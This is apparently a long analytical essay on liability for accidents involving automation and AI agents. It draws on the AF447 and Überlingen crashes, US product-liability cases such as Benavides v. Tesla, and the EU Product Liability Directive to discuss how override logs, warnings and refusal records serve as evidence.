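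A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The remedy is to lower the nose. According to the BEA, the stall warning sounded briefly twice when the trouble began, then continuously from 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying moved the thrust levers to their highest setting and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

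The warning stopped after 54 seconds, just after the captain came back into the cockpit. By then the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It was in a far deeper stall than when the warning began.

The warning stopped because of a rule in the software. The computers detect a stall from the angle of attack, which small vanes on the fuselage measure. When the measured airspeed falls below 60 knots, the computers reject the vanes' readings because the airflow may be too weak to align the vanes properly. Without a valid angle, the warning can't sound. The rule prevents false alarms, and in normal flight an airliner never gets that slow. Flight 447 was falling so steeply that its probes registered almost no forward speed.

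About half a minute later, the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid again, and the warning came back. A pilot who took silence as a sign of safety could have thought that lowering the nose caused the stall. Someone who later read only when the warning started and stopped could make a similar mistake and conclude that the crew had recovered from one stall and entered another, when the aircraft had been in the same stall throughout.

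The misleading silence is at most a partial excuse, because it came after the warning had sounded continuously and correctly for 54 seconds while the pilot did the opposite of what it required.

The BEA lists six events that led to the accident. The first is the inconsistent speed readings, and the other five concern the crew, from the control inputs that upset the flight path to the failure to recognise the stall. Tracing an accident step by step naturally leads an investigator to the cockpit, where the last steps happened, so the number of crew events doesn't show that the pilots deserve nearly all the blame. The BEA's 41 recommendations cover much more, including flight simulators, cockpit design, pilot training and the oversight of airlines.

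The evidence on the substitution test is mixed in this case. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings to ice and landed safely, which suggests that a comparable crew would have coped. Both copilots had also practised flying with unreliable speeds in a simulator within the previous six months. However, the BEA found that neither had trained for it at high altitude, where an aircraft flies much closer to a stall. In Reason's scheme, poor training may still excuse a person who fails the substitution test, and the later trials were largely about training.

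### From acquittal to conviction

French prosecutors and judges conducted their own inquiry alongside the BEA's. Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in August 2019, but the Paris appeal court sent it to trial in May 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. After a second trial in the autumn of 2025, the appeal court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to its summary of key points (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

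The 2023 court found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). Airbus had failed to order the replacement of the type of probe involved in earlier incidents, and had missed the pattern in the airlines' reports. Its cockpit display gave the pilots less detail than the aircraft was sending to engineers on the ground. But the court could not say for certain that any of this had caused the crash, and "a probable causal link isn't sufficient" for a crime. Both companies remained liable to pay compensation because civil law requires less proof of causation.

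The appeal court also found negligence, and this time it found the causal link. The official list, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), names four faults by Airbus:

- The display did not tell the crew, in the first seconds, where the failure came from. The court would have expected such a message after the earliest incidents in which all three probes failed.
- Airbus had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall.
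- It rated the failure of the probes as "major" when "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to order corrective action and ground the aircraft.
- It told the airlines too little and too late about the danger, although it had the means to inform them.

Air France failed in two ways. Its training did not prepare crews for what happened on flight 447. It had also received safety reports about icing from its own pilots in 2008 and 2009 but had not turned them into usable advice.

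The court said each fault contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. Under French criminal law, a company can be guilty of manslaughter through ordinary negligence even if it caused the death only indirectly, whereas an individual who caused it indirectly must have committed a more serious fault. The causal link must still be certain, and the two courts disagreed about whether it was.

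The defence had argued that the pilots' errors were the only cause of the crash and broke the chain of causation between the companies' conduct and the crash. The appeal court rejected this, reasoning that better information and training would have prevented the errors, which were therefore part of that chain. That reasoning is sound in principle, because a company that fails to train its staff for an emergency should not escape liability on the ground that they handled it badly.

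Whether these pilots would have done better with a stall procedure is less certain. According to the court's list, such a procedure would have let the crew respond correctly, and experts considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet. That shows the aircraft could have been recovered if flown well, but not that two startled copilots would have recovered it with one more procedure, given that they did not apply the one they had for unreliable speeds. A fault in the rating of the probes is easier to connect with the crash, because grounding the aircraft would have prevented the stall regardless of what its pilots knew.

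In the invented case, too, narrower permissions or an undo function would have saved the database whatever the engineer did, while a clearer warning would have saved it only if the engineer had read the warning and responded. A court that demands certainty should therefore find it easier to blame the company for the permissions than for the wording of the warning.

The list of faults supports only the conclusion that the pilots' errors were not the sole cause of the AF447 crash. Reports of the verdict go further. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", and Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) also calls them solely culpable. The French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case with an obvious interest in its members' reputation, was more careful.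 Its *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) welcomes the ruling as showing that nobody can reduce the crash to an isolated human error.

The conviction is not final. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026), published on the day of the ruling, that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. It pointed out that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that Air France said it would appeal too. The court reviews how judges applied the law and does not reopen the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. No ruling from the court had become public by early December 2026, more than 17 years after the crash.

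### Überlingen

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, is closer to an override in the strict sense, because one crew received a machine's instruction and did the opposite. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, most of them children. A DHL cargo plane, a Boeing 757 with two pilots, was on a crossing course at the same altitude.

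Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew got a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew got one to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the "climb" instruction. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated the order to descend, and the Tupolev's crew obeyed. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

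An override log from the Tupolev would have shown a correct warning and a crew that flew against it. The German investigators' report of 2004 named this as an immediate cause, along with the controller's late reaction. It also described the conditions behind both:

- The controller, who worked for the Swiss company Skyguide, was alone at two workstations. A colleague was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years.
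- Technicians were working on the system that night. The visual alert for approaching aircraft was off, and so was the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and could not get through.
- The rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid.

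In January 2001, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a controller mixed up their flight numbers. One captain followed the controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft was descending on TCAS advice. They missed each other narrowly, and the evasive manoeuvre injured about a hundred people. An experienced captain at a major airline had thus made the same choice as the Tupolev's crew later made at Überlingen, which is strong evidence that the choice came from unclear rules and not from unusual carelessness. ICAO changed its rules after Überlingen, and pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, so a crew that made the same choice today would be much easier to blame.

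The courts held several parties responsible, partly because different people sued different parties. The airline sued the German state, and in 2006 the regional court in Konstanz ruled for the airline even though its crew had flown against the warning. The court held that air traffic control was a public task that Germany had never validly transferred to Skyguide, so the state was liable for the controllers' mistakes. Germany appealed, but the parties settled before the higher court ruled. In 2007, a Swiss criminal court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others.

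Families of the victims sued Honeywell and ACSS, the makers of the TCAS warning system, in Barcelona. The families argued that TCAS should have reversed its instructions once the Tupolev was descending, and that the manuals did not state clearly enough that pilots must obey it over a controller. The Spanish courts held the makers liable, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2015. Makers can therefore be liable even when their machine's advice was correct, if they failed to foresee that people might not follow it. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft doesn't comply.

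Each court judged only the defendants before it, so these rulings don't establish a single division of responsibility, but they do put most of the burden on organisations. The public had meanwhile directed its anger at the controller, the individual closest to the accident. In February 2004, three months before the investigators published their report, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him.

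### What protection costs

Critics of just culture say that it shields careless people, because if only gross negligence deserves punishment, a pilot or engineer can be mildly careless for years without consequence. Defenders answer that a company can still retrain someone, move them to other work or limit what they may do, all without a finding of blame. That answer is reasonable for a single error but less convincing when someone repeats the same error after retraining, and Reason's last question is rather lenient with such people.

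People also disagree about who decides what counts as gross negligence. A company might label an engineer's lapse gross negligence to protect its product, or an ordinary error to avoid an awkward inquiry into a senior manager. Regulation 376/2014 partly addresses this by requiring organisations to write down their just culture rules in advance, after consulting staff representatives, and by letting employees complain to an outside body.

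The objection on behalf of victims is more serious. People who have lost a relative need evidence, and investigators hold most of it. In the United States, the NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines help with its investigations because it needs their expertise, but it excludes the victims' lawyers. So the companies learn early what went wrong, while the families have to wait for the published facts. The families then can't use the NTSB's conclusions in court.

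The usual reply is that victims lose only the investigators' opinions and can hire experts to interpret the facts, which works for families with a well-funded law firm. The French trials suggest another reply: separation doesn't stop a determined prosecution. The two trials lasted about 17 weeks in total, and the airline's handling of its pilots' safety reports became one of the grounds for convicting it. The protection is meant for the pilot who writes the report, and it would be perverse if a company could use it to hide its failure to act on the report.

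Much of this conflict could disappear for AI incidents if the protection covered what people volunteer but not what machines record. The override log exists whether or not the engineer cooperates, so using it in court doesn't discourage anyone from speaking. But only the engineer can explain why they clicked yes, and using that explanation in court could discourage them from giving it. Cockpit voice recordings are also automatic and are still protected, but they capture private conversation, which an override log normally doesn't. If a log also stores the engineer's screen or messages to colleagues, the case for protecting those parts is as strong as it is for cockpit recordings.

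### Can AI borrow these rules?

Aviation's rules depend on institutions that AI mostly lacks. Pilots and controllers hold licences that require a known amount of training, so investigators can identify a comparable person for the substitution test and judge what was "commensurate with experience and training". An authority can also suspend a licence, which is an option between doing nothing and prosecuting. Someone who supervises a coding agent needs no licence, and two engineers with the same job title may have had very different training, or none.

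The lack of independent investigators is probably the bigger problem. The BEA does not build aircraft or run an airline. In the AWS outage of December 2025, Amazon had developed and deployed the agent, employed the engineer and alone held the logs, and it also announced the cause. Even if its account was correct, outsiders could not check it. An employer in that position can't credibly promise a blame-free inquiry either, because the manager who hears the engineer's explanation may also decide whether the engineer is promoted.

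Parts of the approach are still useful despite both gaps. A substitution test needs comparable engineers and an accurate copy of the screen, and a company can supply both without a licensing system. Its training records can show what it had taught the engineer about overrides. A company can also have one team establish the facts and another decide on discipline, and forbid the first to pass on what witnesses said. Hiring an outside investigator would be better still, if the contract lets the investigator publish findings the company dislikes.

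Such arrangements remain voluntary, and companies will be tempted to adopt only the confidentiality, which costs little and protects them as well as their staff. They have less reason to hire an independent investigator, who costs more and may conclude that the permissions were at fault. A court or regulator should therefore be wary of a company that claims aviation-style confidentiality for its incident reports but has let no outsider examine the logs.

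## Applying product liability and shared fault

Aviation investigators can look for causes separately from assigning blame, but someone still has to pay for the harm. After an accident, the developer of an AI system will often point to the override log and argue that the user ignored a warning. Courts have dealt with that argument for decades, mostly in cases about factory machines, drugs and cars.

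### Defective designs and inadequate warnings

American product liability law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect affects a single item that differs from its intended design, such as a car with a cracked brake line. A design defect affects every item the maker sells. An inadequate warning can make an otherwise sound product defective. Claims about AI usually concern design or warnings, because every copy of a program is the same.

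The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), a ruling in a lawsuit against Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. This test resembles the Hand formula, since both weigh a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

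In a warning claim, the injured person must show that the warning was inadequate and that the inadequacy caused the injury. The maker doesn't have to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows. When a warning is required, Florida courts expect it to describe what could happen to someone who ignores it. A prompt that reads only "Allow this command?" would fail that standard.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. The judge treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage. The company in the invented case might have to rely on its contract with the developer.

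### When a safer design was possible

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises case law in works called Restatements, which many courts follow. Under its 1965 Restatement, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe for those who did was not defective. A developer could win a case under that rule with an override log showing that the user had proceeded despite a warning.

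The Institute reversed this in 1998. Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so if a warning would leave much of that risk in place. The comment's example closely follows *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.*, a 1978 Massachusetts case in which a worker on the back of a garbage truck lost a foot in the compactor. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer. It reasoned that a guard, unlike a warning, can prevent injuries from a moment's inattention or an instinctive movement, and that a worker may have to choose between using a dangerous machine and losing the job.

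In the invented case, the override log helps the developer against a claim about warnings. It doesn't help against the claim that the developer should have included an undo function to guard against hasty clicks. To assess that claim, investigators need design documents and cost estimates more than the log.

The rule requires only reasonable designs, and an agent that can never delete anything is of little use for maintaining databases. Not every state follows the 1998 Restatement. Florida's Supreme Court declined in 2015 to make the Restatement's design test the only one.

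### Foreseeable misuse

A manufacturer must allow for some misuse, even reckless misuse. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver drove a Mercury Cougar, made by Ford, at over 100 miles per hour on tyres safe only up to 85. The tread separated, and the crash killed the driver and injured a passenger. A federal appeals court, applying Louisiana law, upheld Ford's liability for failing to warn adequately. Ford had sold a powerful car to young drivers partly on the appeal of its speed, so it should have expected some of them to drive it that fast.

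The same court reached the opposite result that year under Florida law, in *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft*. The pilot had checked the aircraft carelessly before take-off and misused its instruments, and the court held that this conduct, not the aircraft's design, had caused the accident.

An override log can help decide which of the two cases an AI accident resembles. If hundreds of users override the same block every week, the developer can hardly call the next override unforeseeable. The developer has a much stronger argument if only one user in ten thousand overrides the block and has to pass three explicit warnings first.

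### Removed safety guards

Injured factory workers often sue a machine's maker because workers' compensation law usually prevents them from suing their employer. Two New York cases concern employers who had disabled a safety guard.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), 17-year-old Gerald Robinson worked at a company that moulded plastic beads onto nylon cord. The moulding machine came with a gate that kept hands out while it was running. The employer cut a hole in the gate because the cord would not fit through it, and Robinson's hand went through the hole and into the machine. There was evidence that the maker knew or should have known that its gate made this kind of work impossible. The jury put 40% of the responsibility on the maker and 60% on the employer. New York's highest court threw out the claim against the maker, holding that it was not responsible for a substantial alteration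 that destroyed a key safety feature, no matter how foreseeable the alteration was.

The rule is different if the maker built the product to work without the safety feature. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift to proceed where the overhead guard was designed to be removable.

Many AI agents have a built-in setting that turns off approval prompts. A user who selects it is using the product as the developer built it, so *Lopez* is the closer case. If a company rewrites the agent's code to bypass the monitor, that is more like cutting a hole in the gate. An override log should therefore show how the person got past the safeguard, and the investigator should compare the installed software with the developer's version.

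Even a maker that escapes a design claim may be liable for a missing warning. In 1993 Luis Liriano, also 17 and in his first week at a grocery store, lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder whose guard the store had removed. Hobart, the maker, had sold the grinder in 1961 without a warning against using it unguarded. It began putting warnings on its machines in 1962, after learning that many customers were removing the guards. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), New York's highest court held that *Robinson* does not bar a claim for failure to warn.

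Hobart also argued that anyone can see a meat grinder is dangerous. When the case returned to the federal appeals court in 1999, Judge Guido Calabresi answered that besides pointing out a danger, a warning can tell people about a safer way to do the job, in this case with a guard they may not know exists. The court upheld a judgment based on two jury findings. The first assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store, and the second, from a separate trial, assigned a third to Liriano himself.

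When an AI monitor blocks an action, its message may state the danger without mentioning the alternative. An engineer who needs to free up disk space may still go ahead after reading "This deletes the customer database," but may not if the message adds "Archive it instead?" The log should include the full message, since the developer could be at fault for omitting the alternative.

### Would anyone have heeded a better warning?

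An injured person can't easily prove what they would have done with a better warning. Many American courts therefore presume that the person would have heeded it, and leave the maker to prove otherwise.

New Jersey adopted this presumption in *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), where a ship's electrician had worked around asbestos without any warning. The court upheld the verdict against the asbestos company. It added that in workplace cases the maker can defeat the presumption by proving either that an employee with a meaningful choice would have ignored the warning or that the employer would have taken no precautions.

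An override log is the obvious evidence for such a rebuttal. A developer can argue that an engineer who dismissed sixty prompts would have dismissed a better one as well. But sixty routine approvals are weak evidence of how the engineer would have treated a clear and specific warning. Whether the engineer had a "meaningful choice" also depends on the pressures of the job. An engineer whose manager expects fifty approvals an hour doesn't freely choose to ignore the next prompt.

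In Florida, a claim over a bad warning is harder to win if the user never read it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the warning normally can't have caused the injury in that case, because better wording would have made no difference. The exception is when the user didn't read the warning because the maker had put it in the wrong place or made it hard to find.

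### Warnings given to a professional

Under the learned intermediary rule, drug makers usually fulfil their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who weighs the risks for each patient. The rule did not protect the maker in *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974). An eight-month-old girl, Anita Reyes, received an oral polio vaccine from a nurse at a county clinic in Texas and developed polio. The nurse had read the maker's leaflet but did not pass on its warning, and no doctor had considered the child's case. The appeals court upheld a $200,000 verdict. Wyeth had reason to know that clinics gave out its vaccine without an individual medical judgment, so it had to make sure the warning reached patients or their parents.

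The developer of a medical AI system might similarly argue that it warned the doctor, and that the doctor's override ends its responsibility. *Reyes* suggests examining whether the doctor made a judgment. A log showing that the doctor had the patient's record open for two minutes supports the developer, while one showing three hundred approvals in an afternoon suggests that the developer was relying on a person who could not do the job. The same concern applies to a developer that relies on a company's administrator to pass its warning to the engineers, since it could easily have put the warning on the engineers' screens.

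### Comparative fault

Under older law, an injured person who was even slightly careless often could not recover anything. Most American states now use comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage. The states differ on two points that can matter more than the percentages.

States differ on how much fault an injured person can bear and still recover damages. Under pure comparative fault, someone who is 60% to blame still recovers 40% of the loss. In Florida since 2023, a person who is more than 50% to blame for their own injury generally recovers nothing.

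The outcome also depends on how the law divides damages when several parties share the blame. Suppose a bystander loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to the user. Under several liability, which is Florida's general rule, the developer pays $30,000, and the bystander loses the rest if the user has no money. Under joint and several liability, the bystander can collect all $100,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover $70,000 from the user. If an override log leads the jury to shift blame from the developer to the user, the developer saves money immediately under several liability, but under joint and several liability it saves money only if the user can pay.

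### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested most of these rules. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within the lane and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Autopilot's speed was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and went up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he suffered serious injuries.

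McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds of travel at that speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

#### What the accelerator overrode

In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, but the record supports only a narrower claim. Both sides agreed before trial that he had overridden the 45-mile limit, that he never pressed the pedal more than 20%, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. The car kept steering. The parties disagreed about whether the pedal had also switched off the automatic emergency brake and Autopilot's control of speed and distance.

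"Override" means something else in a later crash in Texas, where a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that this driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. A log that recorded only "driver override" would look the same for both drivers, so logs also need to record which functions the override affected and how far the driver pressed the accelerator.

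Accounts of the warnings also differ. According to Tesla, McGee received one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds before the crash. The pretrial summary judgment order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake, then no other alert until the crash. Time stamps place that alert 66 seconds before impact. Elsewhere, the order mentions one more alert, when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash. The two accounts are consistent only if the other three alerts came in the nine seconds before the braking alert, or if the trial produced new evidence. On either account, an alert more than a minute before the crash did not tell McGee that he was approaching a parked car.

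#### The design and warning claims

The plaintiffs argued that the Model S had three design defects:

- **Where it worked.** The manual told drivers to use the automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on the two-lane road where McGee crashed.
- **How it monitored the driver.** The car checked for hands on the wheel and not for eyes on the road. After repeated warnings it locked the driver out of Autopilot, which the plaintiffs' experts called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again.
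- **What it did about obstacles.** The car's computer detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked.

The strikeouts count against both McGee and Tesla. They show that McGee had received many reminders to pay attention, which makes his lapse much less excusable than a first-time user's. They also show that Tesla's main safeguard against inattention had failed 23 times to change his behaviour, and that he could undo it in seconds. One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed locking drivers out for a week after three forced shutdowns.

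Judge Beth Bloom ruled before trial that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than to warnings. They told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention the risk of injury or death. The manual did mention that risk, but McGee had never read it. Bloom still let the warning claim go to the jury, because the manual was available only on the touchscreen and an expert had testified that it was hard to use.

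She also did not accept that the danger was obvious. She reasoned that although everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking, not everyone knows how far Autopilot can be trusted. McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Some of the evidence on this point was thin. The order cites a Tesla survey in Germany as showing that a significant number of consumers thought the car could drive itself, but the number was 47 out of 675 drivers, or 7%.

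Bloom dismissed two other claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that this particular car differed from its design, and the negligent misrepresentation claim failed as a matter of law.

#### The missing crash data

After a crash, a Tesla normally sends its sensor data to the company's servers in a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. The plaintiffs began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla answered that it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent the file.

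In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot. A hacker who had been taking Autopilot computers apart for years worked on the recovery, according to The Spokesman-Review. The experts also found that the car had sent the file to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data from the start.

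The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it, and asked Bloom to decide the case in their favour on that ground. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains why she refused. She found negligence but not enough evidence of intent, and the plaintiffs had received everything three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the fees and costs that the failure had caused them.

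The file let the plaintiffs show the jury what the car had detected. They argued that its radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact at that speed. Without the file, the best evidence about the crash would have been McGee's admission that he had looked down. The plaintiffs recovered it only because the police had kept the car's computers. A user of an AI agent that runs entirely on the developer's servers has no second copy to recover.

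#### The verdict

Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury found against Tesla on 1 August 2025. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and 33% to Tesla. Compensatory damages came to $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee's share of the fault did not reduce the punitive damages, which made up 82% of that total. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

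#### Tesla's case

Tesla argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped for an obstacle parked off the road, at night, at 62 miles per hour, with the driver's foot on the accelerator. Emergency brakes of that time reacted to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Making them react to objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and sudden braking, which can also cause crashes. Under Florida law, juries judge a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. Tesla adds that more than 70 models had driver assistance and that only one, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, restricted it to certain roads.

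This is a strong answer to the claim about braking, but a weaker one to the other two design claims, which concern whether McGee should have been able to use Autopilot there at all. Tesla clearly could have limited it to suitable roads, since Cadillac had done so with its system and Tesla's own manual specified where automatic steering should be used. Wide use of a less cautious design is evidence that the design was reasonable, but not proof, as Learned Hand held in a case about tugboats without radios.

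Causation is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. If the car had refused to switch on Autopilot, McGee might have driven by hand and still dropped his phone and reached for it. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that it would be speculative to say otherwise. The plaintiffs reply that Autopilot made McGee complacent, so he took a risk he would not have taken while steering himself. Research on automation supports this as a general tendency, and McGee's belief in his "copilot" is evidence that it applied to him. A jury could reasonably find the plaintiffs' account more likely than not, which is all the law requires, but another jury could have decided the other way.

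Tesla also warns that makers will hesitate to add safety features if a reckless driver's misuse can make them liable. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other groups, makes the same argument and says that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless customers can misuse it. The concern is legitimate, but it assumes that the feature made driving safer overall. Neither Tesla nor the Chamber can show that it did by pointing out that Autopilot was new.

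Tesla's complaint about the data evidence deserves more sympathy. Bloom had found no bad faith before the trial, and during the trial she ruled that the missing file had no bearing on punitive damages. But she let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. According to Tesla, Cummings told the press that the jury understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. Cummings was an expert witness and doesn't know what the jurors were thinking, but if she is right, most of the award is punishment for a cover-up the judge had not found.

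#### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

On 9 July 2026, Tesla's supporters filed their briefs, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the three states want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

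Florida law generally sets such a limit, but its effect depends on whether the court starts from the full $129 million or only from Tesla's share. Three times the full amount is $387 million, well above the award. Tesla wants the court to use its own share, and argues that the Constitution requires an even lower limit:

| | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's verdict | $200 million | $243 million |
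| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |

Tesla mainly argues that it should pay no punitive damages. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court barred them in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, finding that Tesla had followed industry practice and repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts have to follow state law on such questions, so this argument may be Tesla's best chance of a large reduction in damages. Winning on it would leave in place the finding that Tesla was 33% at fault.

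### The new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The only software it excludes is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after its sale, and any applicable safety requirements. The developer also remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

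Under the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. This is close to the reasoning in *Uloth*, and it would make an override log less useful to a developer than under the 1965 Restatement. An engineer's inattention at the 61st prompt looks like such a lapse, but disabling every safeguard on a live system after reading a warning against it probably does not.

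Monitors may face a stricter standard than other software. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose, and the preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm. A monitor that misses one dangerous action in six is not automatically defective, since nobody can expect perfection, but a developer that advertises it as reliable protection would find those misses harder to defend.

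Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. If a third party was partly at fault, the developer still owes the injured person the full amount, but can try to recover some of it from the third party under national law.

Under these rules, the victims in Key Largo could have claimed all their compensatory damages from Tesla, provided that they proved a defect and that it caused their injuries. McGee's 67% share of the fault would have been a matter between him and Tesla. If McGee had been hurt, his carelessness could have reduced his claim to little or nothing. An override therefore matters much more to a claim by the person who made it than to a claim by a bystander. If the agent in the invented case had erased a private customer's family photos, the developer could not reduce that customer's claim by blaming the engineer.

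Tesla's argument about the other cars of 2019 would also be weaker in Europe. Developers there can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on usual industry practice.

### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal product liability law for AI, so the outcome depends largely on state law. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Under the bill, a deployer could be liable in the developer's place if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it, similar to the division of liability in *Robinson*.

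The SAFE AI Act would make developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. None of the three major frontier AI proposals in Congress, including this one, had become law by 4 December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will need to be reintroduced.

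If Congress adopted the SAFE AI Act's rule, override logs would probably become central to disputes over the word "unintended". If an agent deleted a stranger's files after a user overrode a block, the developer could argue that the user intended the deletion. The stranger could answer that the user only meant to finish a task. A record of the click alone would support either side, but the text of the warning and the user's original request could show what the user had agreed to.

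## Reading refusals and flags as evidence of what the developer knew

While an override log mostly draws attention to the user, refusal records and flags can draw it to the developer, because they show that the developer's system had classified something as dangerous before anyone was harmed.

In court, the developer can present a refusal as proof that the safeguard worked and the user got round it, while the claimant can present the same refusal as proof of notice. Notice means that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and the claimant can then argue that the developer did too little about it.

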